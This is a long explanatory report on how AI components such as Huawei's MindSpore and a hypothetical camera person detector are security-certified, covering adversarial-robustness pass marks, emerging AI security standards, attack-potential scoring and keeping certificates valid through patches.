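Huawei filled in the blanks with eleven attacks and two defences. Five of the attacks assume the attacker knows the model's parameters, and the other six need only its outputs. Huawei tested a small network, LeNet5, on handwritten digits and a larger one, ResNet50, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

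These are the only functional requirements in either certificate, and none concerns access control, updates or audit records. That is defensible for a library that developers run on protected computers, but it means an EAL4 certificate for AI software can leave out most of what a buyer would expect security to include.

Brown and colleagues described version 1.2 as "Part 2 conformant", although Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) claims "extended". This was probably a clerical error, and Brown's report on version 1.9 uses the right term. But the error matters because that line is where a buyer would learn that some requirements came from outside the standard.

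The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, also helped Huawei's team set the security objectives in the claims it tested, according to an announcement on the MindSpore website. Zhang Kaifan, the laboratory's chief operating officer in Asia, said in the announcement that the security functions of AI products had not yet been defined. A laboratory that knows the standard is a sensible partner for writing the first set. But there was no protection profile to compare the claims against, so the certification body was the only independent check on whether they were demanding enough.

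### How the pass marks work

One of the attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of step-by-step pixel change that Hector and colleagues made. Huawei used five steps and limited the change in each colour value to 8/255 of its range. It then hardened ResNet50 against PGD with the same settings.

| ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Clean pictures | Pictures under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before hardening | 94.93% | 0% |
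| Accuracy after hardening | 83.49% | 43.55% |
| Pass mark | 66.79% | 34.84% |

Hardening raised the model's accuracy on attacked pictures from zero to more than 40%, but it also more than tripled the error rate on clean pictures, from 5.07% to 16.51%.

Each pass mark is 80% of the accuracy that Huawei itself measured after hardening:

0.8 × 83.49% = 66.79%, and 0.8 × 43.55% = 34.84%

Some tolerance is reasonable, because training involves chance and two runs rarely give the same model. But this tolerance is so wide that the software would still have passed if the hardened model got a third of the clean pictures wrong and nearly two thirds of the attacked ones.

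The bigger problem is that the pass mark depends on the score being tested. Suppose Huawei had offered a useless defence against the fast gradient sign method, a simpler single-step attack that cut ResNet50's accuracy to 15.98%. The "hardened" model would score 94.93% on clean pictures and 15.98% on attacked ones, the same as without the defence. The pass marks would be 75.94% and 12.78%, so the useless defence would pass.

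The rule for attacks has the same weakness. If an attack leaves the model with accuracy *x*, Huawei sets the pass mark at *x* + 0.2 × (1 − *x*), and the attack passes if the accuracy in the test is lower. An attack that changed nothing would leave ResNet50 at 94.93%, below the pass mark of 95.94%, so it would count as effective.

Huawei's real figures are far from these extremes, and evaluators would presumably have objected if they weren't. Its defence against the one-step attack raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 15.98% to 60.41%. Even the weakest attack on ResNet50 cut its accuracy to 64.38%. But the tests show only that the software roughly reproduces its vendor's results. The buyer has to judge whether 43.55% is good enough for a product.

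For a buyer, the ResNet50 figures are a better guide than the LeNet5 ones, though still a rough one, because photographs of front doors have more in common with CIFAR-10 than with handwritten digits. LeNet5 kept 93.93% accuracy on attacked digits after being hardened against PGD, which could make the problem look closer to solved than it is. Real attackers can also take more than five steps, and Hector and colleagues took 40.

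Huawei gave exactly the same defence figures for version 1.9 as for version 1.2. Only three of the attack results changed, all for attacks that don't use the model's parameters. Huawei may have carried the other figures over from the earlier document, or it may have fixed the random choices in training so that the results repeat exactly. Either way, moving from EAL2 to EAL4 brought more evidence for the same claims but did not require the defences to perform better.

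### What the laboratory did in six weeks

For version 1.9, the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's test cases and added tests to check the version and to see whether MindArmour's attack pictures also fooled other AI models. They then spent six weeks on penetration testing, mainly attacking MindSpore's hardened models with pictures made by other AI frameworks. This was a better choice than running Huawei's attacks again, because a defence that works against the attacks in its own toolbox can still be poor against attacks from elsewhere.

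Brown reports that the evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities, even though the product's hardened model got 56% of attacked pictures wrong in Huawei's own test. This is probably because Huawei never claimed the model would resist every attack, so accuracy below the pass mark would contradict the security target, but one picture that fooled the model would not. The full evaluation report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which frameworks the evaluators used, how strong they made the attacks or how close the results came to the pass marks.

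The effort was also six weeks, as in the EAL2 evaluation. At EAL4 the evaluators should also search academic work, but the public reports don't show whether this changed the attacks they tried.

Huawei drafted the security target for version 1.9 on 5 July 2022 by updating the one for version 1.2, and finished it on 26 February 2024. Several of the revisions in between changed only version numbers. The certificate followed on 15 April 2024, a little over 21 months after the first draft.

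The certificate is valid until 15 April 2029, and sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* page lists it as active, with no maintenance updates. It covers only version 1.9. The latest entry in MindSpore's *Release Notes* is for version 2.11.0, and Huawei stopped releasing MindInsight after version 2.3. According to its *ModelArts Container Image EOS Announcement*, Huawei Cloud ended service for its MindSpore 2.6 software image in June 2026, a year after launch. It recommends moving to the latest image regularly to avoid vulnerabilities, which developers can't do if they stay on the certified version.

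### What a buyer may conclude

Suppose that the camera company trained its person detector with MindSpore 1.9 and wants to know what the certificate adds.

The company can conclude that a competent laboratory checked MindArmour's attacks and defences on two well-known networks and got roughly the results that Huawei published, and that evaluators looked at how Huawei develops the software and handles reported flaws. That makes MindArmour a reasonable tool for attacking the company's own detector before release. If the company published the detector's accuracy before and after those attacks, with the attack settings, buyers would learn more from those figures than from the certificate.

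The company can't conclude from the certificate that its detector resists attacks. The evaluators tested networks that classify images, whereas a person detector also has to find people in a cluttered scene. The certificate also doesn't show that the software running the model on the camera is free of memory errors, because running a trained model was out of scope. The evaluated platforms are computers running Ubuntu, Windows 10 or Huawei's EulerOS, so the company's camera probably isn't a supported configuration.

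The MindSpore website announced the 2022 certificate under a headline about the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified". The evaluators hadn't assessed whether MindSpore was trustworthy in general, and someone who read only the headline would probably expect far more than two defences for image classifiers. Even so, Huawei published named attacks, their settings and the accuracy it measured, which few vendors of AI components have done. A competitor could criticise those figures or try to beat them.

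### A German audit of a deployed service

Huawei also reports an assessment of a working AI service, its cloud service for optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in images. The assessment used AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services that Germany's BSI published in February 2021. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains that AIC4 extends its general criteria for cloud security, known as C5. An auditor examines the provider's processes from development to operation, including those for data management, robustness and bias. The provider must control access to its training data and consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management.

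AIC4 covers much of what the MindSpore certificates leave out. Under the Common Criteria, Huawei could assume that the training data were trustworthy and that nobody would retrain the model in use. BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is intended for services that keep improving by using training data, so an auditor has to look at how the provider manages those changes.

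According to the MindSpore website, Huawei Cloud's OCR service passed the assessment in December 2021. Huawei's engineers had attacked OCR models with MindArmour and found that a model for locating text boxes was only 66% accurate under attack. They then developed techniques that detected attacked pictures with over 95% accuracy. Because the second figure measures how well the techniques detect attacks, the results don't show that text recognition under attack improved from 66% to 95%. Both figures are Huawei's own measurements, not the auditor's.

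Huawei's article is the only source for MindSpore's pass, and it doesn't name the auditor. BSI can't confirm the result because it takes no part in AIC4 audits and doesn't receive the reports. The article also refers to "AIC4 certification", but BSI states that no certification procedure for AIC4 exists. A customer would have to ask Huawei for the audit report, as BSI recommends, and check which auditor wrote it and what limits on robustness it records.

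BSI acknowledges those limits. It calls the extent to which anyone can audit robustness an open question, and requires providers to analyse the problem, take measures and describe what remains. A buyer could therefore learn a good deal from an AIC4 report about how a service deals with attacks, even if the report contains no equivalent of the 34.84% pass mark. The MindSpore certificates, by contrast, give exact numbers, but for models that nobody sells.

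### Certificates for AI since then

Huawei described MindSpore 1.2 as the first AI framework with a Common Criteria certificate. It is hard to establish how many AI products have been certified since, because MindSpore 1.9 has appeared on the public list under "Other Devices and Systems", and a certified camera or firewall may contain a model that its listing doesn't mention.

Vendors also have options outside the Common Criteria, such as the security certification for AI systems offered by the American assurance organisation HITRUST. It covers generative and predictive systems and those based on hand-written rules. It focuses on the parts that AI adds, such as the model and the platform it runs on, and leaves privacy, ethics and transparency to other assessments. Organisations that only use somebody else's AI system are not eligible.

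Companies can also have their management of AI audited against the standard ISO 42001. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* points out that the 2025 rules for these audits don't cover individual AI systems, so a camera maker could pass without anyone trying to fool its detector. BSI now also writes criteria for particular industries. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests test methods and tools for banks and insurers.

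## Writing security requirements for a machine-learning component

Huawei wrote its own requirements for MindSpore because the Common Criteria catalogue had none for resisting attempts to fool a model. A vendor can avoid that work by leaving the model out of the evaluation. In March 2025 the Swedish firewall maker Clavister announced that its latest "AI-powered" software had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the security target did not include the software's AI functions.

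Ready-made requirements would give vendors less reason to do this and would let buyers compare results. Several groups are drafting them, and three had talks on the programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026. Each group starts from a different part of the existing framework.

### Where the new rules could go

The most direct method is to add functional requirements about models to the catalogue, so that other vendors don't have to invent their own class as Huawei did. A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 26160, may contain such a class. According to ISO, the standard will also add notes for evaluators to the existing assurance requirements and to the work units, which are the tasks in the evaluation manual.

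Unlike a functional requirement, which changes what the vendor promises, a note changes how evaluators check existing promises. At EAL4, for example, the vendor must keep the items that make up its product under version control. A note could have evaluators count the camera's training pictures among those items, and the vendor would then have to show who could add to them. But notes alone can't set a pass mark, so if no requirement covers the patterned jacket, evaluators have no figure to hold the detector to.

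DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* gives the project's start date as 3 February 2026, and ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working group's draft. Schemes such as EUCC would still need to adopt the finished text.

ANSSI, the French agency, began work earlier, in 2025, with a group that includes French evaluation laboratories. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has produced generic approaches that use the Common Criteria with some extensions and don't target particular uses or evaluation levels. ANSSI now wants international approval for them. With a generic method, the camera's vendor wouldn't have to wait for a protection profile for cameras. But each laboratory would have to decide what good resistance means for a camera, a car or a malware scanner, and laboratories could disagree.

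CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has written a modular protection profile for any system that uses machine learning. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this profile with evaluations that concentrate on exploiting the model. Under the profile, evaluators would carry out conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing on the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, prEN 18282. For the camera, they might try to swap the model file, raise the threshold or break into the server that holds the training pictures.

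Laboratories could start on this with their current staff. But a burglar who wears a patterned jacket to fool the detector doesn't tamper with any of those assets. Whether evaluators would test for this attack depends on whether they treat the detector's correct output as an asset to protect.

Academic researchers have proposed a larger change. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, certify the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. For each of these factors, the certification authority defines a property *p*, a target of certification *ToC* and a way of collecting evidence *E*:

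*CM* = ⟨*p*, *ToC*, *E*⟩

They applied this to a malware detector that reads a computer's performance measurements. The attacker alters the measurements to hide the malware.

| Factor | Property | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains no poisoned examples | A technique that flags suspicious examples found none | Pass |
| Process | Training used randomised smoothing and adversarial training, which means training on altered examples | The training code and saved checkpoints showed neither | Fail |
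| Model | Attacks on the model are ineffective | The detector had to catch more than 95% of the disguised malware and caught none | Fail |

Separate results are more informative than a single verdict because the missing defences in training help explain why the model failed. But the scheme allows a certificate for each factor, so this detector's vendor could hold a valid certificate for its training data while the product misses every disguised sample. The data result also depends on how good the flagging technique is. A supplier that had found a better defence would fail the process check for not using the two named techniques.

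The process factor does address a malicious supplier. But reading the code and checkpoints might not expose the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because its trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. To rule out this backdoor, the laboratory would have to choose the numbers itself and repeat the training.

| Approach | Would the laboratory test the patterned jacket? | Would it examine the training data? | Can the camera's vendor use it now? |
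|---|---|---|---|
| New functional requirements | Yes, if the vendor claims resistance | Only if a requirement covers them | Only by writing its own, as Huawei did |
| Notes for evaluators | Possibly, during the vulnerability analysis | Probably, as part of the development evidence | No |
| Conventional testing of AI-specific assets | Not necessarily | Yes, for protection against tampering | Only if a certification body accepts the profile |
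| Separate certificates for data, process and model | Yes | Yes | No scheme offers it |

A vendor could combine these methods by claiming resistance to the jacket, following notes on how to store the training data, and having testers try to swap the model file.

### What the finished and draft standards require

European and international bodies outside the Common Criteria have moved faster. ETSI adopted a European standard for AI security, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles that cover AI systems from design to disposal. It builds on guidelines from British and American cyber agencies and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

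For the camera, the most important provisions are these:

- Whoever trains the detector must design it to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
- The trainer must record where any public training data came from, since people usually discover poisoning after training, if they discover it at all.
- The trainer must release cryptographic hashes of the model components it passes to others, so that they can check that the files are genuine.
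- A camera company that uses someone else's model must assess its AI-specific risks and run its own evaluations of the model again.
- If the trainer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the company that deploys the model, which must tell the users.

The duty to disclose unresolved threats may help buyers most. A vendor that knows a printed pattern defeats its detector, and can't fix the problem, would have to say so. The duty to withstand attacks is harder to enforce because ETSI sets no figure for it, so two vendors with very different detectors could both claim to meet it. ETSI leaves guidance on evaluating conformance to a companion document, TS 104 216, and recommends independent testing but doesn't require it.

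ISO/IEC 27090 has a publication date of 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so a certification body cannot certify against it. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, covering their consequences and how to detect and mitigate them. An annex links attacks to assets and life-cycle stages.

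A camera vendor could use this as a checklist when it lists the threats in its security target, since evaluators don't check that list for completeness. The same review criticises the standard for largely disregarding insiders and accidents. Neglecting insiders is a serious omission for a licensed detector, because the people who trained it are best placed to plant a backdoor.

The draft *prEN 18282* could have the most legal weight, because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it to support the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. It covers poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model, and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. Providers must also test their systems, and the clause on adversarial testing covers what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

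The draft would leave some decisions to the provider. Where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. That is sensible because defences keep failing, but it means more depends on the judgement of whoever reads the justification. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so providers would probably set the pass marks for particular products themselves. An ordinary home camera isn't a high-risk AI system, so its vendor wouldn't have to apply the standard but could do so voluntarily.

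The German public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026), and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, a laboratory that objected to a weak acceptance criterion in July may see no change until a second edition.

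The European Commission must then list the standard. Listing EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about three months from its adoption on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be listed in April 2027, in time for the high-risk rules that apply from December.

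### A short security target for the person detector

A vendor that wants to claim something about the patterned jacket still has to choose its own number. Here is how the camera company could do it, with the detector alone as the target of evaluation:

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | Detector version 4: the model file, the software that runs it, the input processing and the decision threshold of 0.6 |
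| Threat | A burglar who can buy the same camera approaches the door with a printed pattern, so that the owner gets no alert |
| First assumption | The owner mounts the camera as the manual describes, two to three metres up and with the whole path in view |
| Second assumption | The camera's firmware loads only model files that the vendor has signed and lets only the owner change the threshold |
| Requirement | With the strongest printed pattern up to 50 cm square that the laboratory can make or find in ten working days, the detector alerts the owner on at least 90% of visits in each of three lighting conditions, and it sends no more than one false alert a day |

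Each assumption is one that a buyer could check. The owner can read the manual, and a separate evaluation could cover the firmware.

The requirement limits false alerts because a detector that sent alerts constantly would never miss a burglar. It covers the strongest pattern because a burglar would choose that one. A "visit" is one person's walk up to the door, and one alert on the way is enough. The printed shirt that Xu and colleagues tested hid its wearer from a detector 57% of the time. If a visit gave the camera 20 independent looks at the shirt, the chance that the wearer would stay hidden in all of them would be 0.57^20, or about 1 in 76,000. Real frames are far from independent, because the same light and posture last for seconds, so only a test can give the true figure.

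The laboratory would carry out the test in four steps:

1. The evaluators get the model file, which saves them the time a burglar would need to extract it. They spend ten working days making patterns and collecting published ones.
2. They try each pattern on ten visits and keep the one that causes the most misses.
3. In each lighting condition, they record 167 new visits with that pattern, using people of different builds in different clothes. The detector passes if it misses no more than ten visits.
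4. They leave the camera running for a week at a door with passing cars and pets, and count the false alerts.

The numbers in the third step come from the binomial distribution. If a detector's true miss rate is exactly 10%, the chance that it misses ten or fewer of 167 independent visits is

Σ C(167, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(167−*k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 10, or about 0.048

A detector that only just reaches 90%, or does worse, therefore passes less than one time in 20. The laboratory could get almost the same protection from 29 visits without a miss, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047, but this smaller test is unfair to good products. A detector that alerts on 95% of visits would pass it only 23% of the time, compared with 78% for the larger test. Even with the larger test, that detector would pass in all three lighting conditions only about half the time (0.78³ ≈ 0.47), so a careful vendor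 would want a detector that alerts on about 97% of visits before claiming 90%.

The vendor will choose its figure with its own test results in mind, as Huawei did. But here the laboratory finds the attack, and a buyer can compare the figures if, for example, one vendor claims 90% and another 60% under the same test. The target leaves out poisoned training data and backdoors, so the result is not evidence about either.

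### Scoring a pattern that others can copy

The laboratory would also score the attack potential of any successful pattern, using the same table as for the voltage glitch. An expert might buy the camera, spend three weeks developing a sticker that hides anyone who wears it, and post the file online. A burglar with no technical knowledge could then print it.

| Factor | Making the sticker | Copying the sticker |
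|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks: 4 | An afternoon: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Rented graphics processors, counted as standard: 0 | Printer: 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **0** |

At 10 points the camera can pass at AVA_VAN.2 but fails at AVA_VAN.3. At 0 points it fails at every level. The same camera can therefore pass or fail at AVA_VAN.2, depending on whether the sticker is already public on the day of the evaluation.

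Time and expertise are poor measures of how hard it is to fool a camera's detector with a printed pattern, because only one person has to supply them. If 500 burglars use a pattern that took an expert three weeks of work, the expert's time comes to about 14 minutes per burglar. Unskilled people can also use a published exploit for a memory error, but a memory error is usually easier to repair cleanly than a weakness to a printed pattern. The same pattern may also work on rival cameras that use the same open-source detector.

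The camera passes at AVA_VAN.3 instead of failing if the evaluator counts the rented processors as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points and brings the total to 14. The score for knowledge of the product is also doubtful. Keeping the model secret would add points, yet Hector and colleagues copied a model by attacking the chip that ran it.

The expert can practise at home for as long as necessary, but the burglar gets one attempt at a real door and may be filmed if it fails. The window-of-opportunity factor does not capture this difference, which favours the camera. The table also has no factor for reliability, so a sticker that works half the time scores the same as one that always works. France's cheaper CSPN evaluations would have much the same problems, because the rating table in ANSSI's *Critères pour évaluation en vue d'une CSPN* (2024) follows the Common Criteria manual.

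The ISO/IEC 25959 project aims to adapt the table to deep learning. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Japanese telecoms research company KDDI Research, reports that eight national standards bodies supported the project and that its eight editors come from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States. The editors are developing realistic attack scenarios and may later try out their scores on a model target of evaluation. DIN lists the document as a working draft.

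The original proposal appears in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (the British Standards Institution, not the German agency). Its scope includes video surveillance. It would describe the five factors in terms that researchers already use, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much computing time the attack takes, how many queries it needs and how noticeable the result is. It would also map the four grades of attacker to the three assurance levels in EU law.

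These changes would settle the argument about rented processors. They would help less with copying, because computing time and queries measure the effort of making a sticker, not the effort of reusing it. How noticeable the sticker is hardly matters at an empty doorstep. A better rule might be to score making and copying separately, and to judge the camera by the lower score once a working pattern is public.

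Whether laboratories test the sticker attack would also depend on how the standard classifies the camera. Under the proposal, laboratories would leave out attacks that train a model to generate patterns, including the sticker, when a product is for "non-security critical personal use". For products with significant risk, such as an automated checkout, they would concentrate on physical attacks that have worked in the real world, which would include the sticker. A home security camera is for personal use but is also critical to security, so its vendor would have reason to argue for the lower class.

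### Whether the numbers would mean anything

Critics can fairly say that a pass mark becomes outdated. Attackers can tune their methods to a defence, as Nasr and colleagues did, and an EUCC certificate can last five years. A requirement that names specific attacks, as Huawei's did, will become outdated fastest. The draft for the camera instead limits the pattern's size and the laboratory's time, so a laboratory repeating the evaluation in 2029 would use the best attacks available then.

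That doesn't cover the years in between. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing assessment of AI systems, on the grounds that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough. A vendor could automatically rerun attacks on stored footage every week, but it couldn't automate the physical test, which took 501 walks up a garden path. The vendor should therefore give the date of the physical test wherever it advertises the resulting figure.

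The shortage of skills is a problem today. According to the British page, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title between 2022 and 2024, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic kind of memory error. At 20 minutes a paper, one evaluator would need about 23 weeks to read the papers on adversarial attacks, and there are another 613 on poisoning attacks. An entire evaluation at a low assurance level should take a few months.

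A table adapted to deep learning would help by reducing how much evaluators have to read, since they could discard any attack that needs a stronger attacker than the product must withstand. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* already lists test techniques and identifies those that need full knowledge of the model. Training should help too, and the ICCC programme included a report by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on a common competence framework for evaluators and certifiers.

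AI tools can also do some of the reading, although a panel description in ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* lists the reliability of AI-assisted analysis and the loss of evaluators' skills among the risks. SGS Brightsight's work on MindSpore shows that at least one laboratory could do this kind of testing in 2022. The shortage therefore seems more like a reason to expect delays and high prices than a reason not to write requirements.

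The hardest objection to answer is that a test result holds only for the data behind it. Huawei's hardened networks did far better on attacked images of digits than on attacked photographs. Testing the real camera at a real door removes the largest gap between the test and actual use, but results from a laboratory's front path in spring may not hold on a snowy porch in January.

Better statistics help a little, and ISO/IEC are drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing how robust neural networks are. But statistics can only describe the conditions sampled, and each new condition in the camera's test adds 167 visits, or about five and a half hours at two minutes a visit. Ten more conditions, such as snow, fog or a visitor in a wheelchair, would take about seven working days. The laboratory should also choose the scenes itself and keep them from the vendor, who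 could otherwise train the detector on them. A vendor that can't afford this testing can claim less, for example daylight only, as long as it prints that limit on the box beside "AI person detection".

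## Keeping a certificate valid when the software or the model changes

The tests in the draft security target cover one detector, version 4 with a threshold of 0.6, so a certificate based on them would cover only that version. If the vendor ships version 4.1 a month later, owners have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing an update that may fix a publicly known memory error in the camera.

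Makers of health apps in Germany already have this problem. A position paper in the Bundestag lobby register complains that BSI certifies one specific version of an app and accepts no wildcard such as "1.0.*", so every change requires at least a maintenance procedure. The paper argues that this blocks urgent updates and makes patients less safe. It is a lobbying document, but the conflict it describes is real, because medical-device law requires the same companies to keep their software up to date and secure.

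### Minor and major changes

Under EUCC, a vendor that changes a certified product and wants to keep the certificate sends the certification body an impact analysis report. The report lists each change, the documents affected and the vendor's conclusion about the effect on assurance. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. In its December 2025 amendment, the European Commission defined a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate". If the change is minor, the body adds a maintenance report and the certificate remains valid, but if it is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply.

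The size of a change doesn't determine whether it counts as minor or major. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024), European guidance for smart cards, treats moving code within the same memory as minor if the analysis finds no side effects, but changing the flow of a PIN check as major. Re-synthesising a whole chip, which means using design software to lay out the circuit again, is also major, even if the chip's function stays the same. The guidance treats the result as a physically new chip and calls for full testing.

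Retraining a detector is the nearest equivalent in software. The new version still takes a picture and returns a score, but every parameter may have changed, and the old test results don't show where it will fail.

The Commission's examples of major changes include those that fix an exploitable vulnerability, so the updates owners need most are also the most likely to need laboratory evaluation. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which set the international arrangement's rules until a newer edition replaced it in February 2024, says that a bug fix can be minor or major because nobody can predict how far its effects will reach.

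Those 2021 rules also treat a source code change as minor if the product has only an EAL1 certificate, because source code was never part of the evidence. Taken literally, they would let a vendor with an EAL1 certificate retrain its detector as often as it liked, even though the evaluators never looked inside it, while a vendor at EAL4 would have to go back to the laboratory. A certification body could object that the retrained detector no longer does what the security target claims, but it would first need a reason to suspect this.

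Maintenance doesn't cover new attacks either. CCDB says that a maintained certificate shows only that the vendor's changes did no harm. A vendor that wants to know whether the product resists attacks discovered since the evaluation has to request a re-assessment, in which the same laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. Under EUCC, a product that fails loses its certificate, though the certification body may issue a new one with a different scope. A shopper who sees a recent maintenance report could easily assume that the product was tested against recent attacks.

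### Monthly updates against a ten-week re-evaluation

Suppose the vendor updates the camera on the first of every month, each update counts as major, and re-evaluation takes ten weeks from submission to certificate. The laboratory evaluates one version at a time and always takes the newest. Version 4.0 is already certified.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Version on cameras | Newest certified version |
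|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Vendor releases 4.1 and submits it | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 1 March | Vendor releases 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 April | Vendor releases 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 11 April | 4.1 passes, vendor submits 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 May | Vendor releases 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 June | Vendor releases 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 20 June | 4.3 passes, vendor submits 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

From 1 February onwards, an owner who installs every update never has a certified version. The vendor keeps paying for re-evaluations, but each certificate describes software that the vendor has already replaced.

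If a review takes *D* days and the vendor releases a version every *M* days, the share of time that an up-to-date owner spends on a certified version is at most

1 − *D*/*M*

and zero if *D* is longer than *M*. With monthly releases, a seven-day review would give about 77%. With a 70-day review, the vendor could reach 90% only by releasing an update every 700 days, which would be a terrible way to run a security camera.

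The vendor could hold each update back until it passes. Owners would then always have a certified version, but every fix would reach them at least ten weeks late.

### Certifying the way a vendor makes patches

Neither the Common Criteria nor its evaluation manual has a dedicated method for re-certifying a patched product, according to *Towards Creating an Extension for Patch Management* by jtsec, a Spanish security evaluation company. ISO/IEC TS 9569, a 2023 technical specification, is meant to fill this gap with a new family of assurance requirements called ALC_PAM. Evaluators examine the first version of the product and the processes the vendor will use to patch it. According to the specification's scope section, these requirements include no evaluation or testing of the final product (ISO/IEC, 2023).

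EUCC has its own patch procedure, which a vendor can include when it first applies for a certificate. The vendor describes how it develops and releases patches and how the camera installs them, and the laboratory checks that the mechanism works as described. After that, according to the scheme's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, there are three routes, each with a deadline of five working days:

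- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it and the certificate doesn't change.
- If the patch is a predetermined minor change, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor sends it for re-evaluation and may ship it in the meantime.

If fixing a less serious vulnerability requires a major change, the fix goes through the ordinary review. The first route is very lenient toward a vendor that left the detector out of its certificate, because the vendor can replace the whole model every month and only has to report the change.

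The earliest results come from genua, a German firewall maker, and the laboratory secuvera, which used a draft of the method before the specification was final. For the firewall genugate, the vendor's impact analysis is dated 2 June 2023 and BSI's approval 25 September, 115 days later (BSI, 2023). For a second product, genuscreen, the dates are 11 August and 17 November, 98 days apart (BSI, 2023). BSI described both as "fast track" procedures.

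Both approvals also covered new hardware, and genugate's included a renewed site audit, so a patch alone might have been approved faster. For genuscreen, the vendor's final security analysis is dated 11 October, only 37 days before the approval, but that is still more than a month. The approval covered the whole step from patch level 11 to patch level 15, so the vendor had published several patches by the time BSI confirmed that the assurance still held. BSI advised customers in that position to ask for a recertification and, in the meantime, to decide for themselves whether to use uncertified patches.

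genua has kept using the method. The certificate that BSI (2026) issued for genugate 11.0 is at EAL4 with additions that include ALC_PAM.1, and runs until February 2031. Other parties are adopting the method too. BSI's *Product certification IT security certification scheme Common Criteria CC* now includes a process variant for patch management and drops the old two-year limit on maintaining a certificate through minor changes. The Swedish laboratory Combitech has recommended the specification since December 2025, according to Staaf (2026), in *Combitech EUCC Services*. A BSI certifier and secuvera's laboratory manager were due to report on their experience in Rome on 1 October 2026. ICCC's *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (2026), the announcement of their talk, promises surprises and asks whether the method is flexible enough for real situations.

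BSI wants to go further. ICCC's *Certification Strategy of the Federal Office for Information Security* (2026) gives the agency's final goal as letting vendors update software "without involving evaluation facilities and certification bodies", provided there is enough assurance in the development process. A pilot for health apps began in February 2026. According to Fiscal Solutions' *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification*, a trade summary, BSI certifies the developer's process for three years with annual audits, and the app then keeps its certificate through updates without a maintenance procedure or even a change notification. That would answer the app makers' complaint, but it also removes the last outside check on a new version before patients use it.

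### Vulnerabilities found after certification

After certification under EUCC, the vendor must monitor reports of vulnerabilities in the product and its known dependencies, publish a way for outsiders to report them, record each one and analyse its impact. Where relevant, it must also recalculate the attack potential against the certificate's AVA_VAN level. A vendor whose certified chip is used in other certified products must warn the holders of those certificates. Under this rule, Estonia might have learned of the ROCA vulnerability sooner.

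If the analysis shows that only an attacker stronger than those the product must withstand could exploit the weakness, it counts as residual and the vendor monitors it. If the weakness is exploitable and the vendor can fix it, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If the vendor can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The sticker that hides its wearer can remain a residual weakness in a camera whose AVA_VAN.2 certificate includes the detector, until someone posts the file online and the sticker's score drops from 10 points to 0. The vendor must then repair the detector, which counts as a major change, or lose the certificate. A competitor that left its detector out of the evaluation has nothing to report, even if the sticker fools its camera just as well, because the sticker doesn't affect anything the competitor's certificate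 covers.

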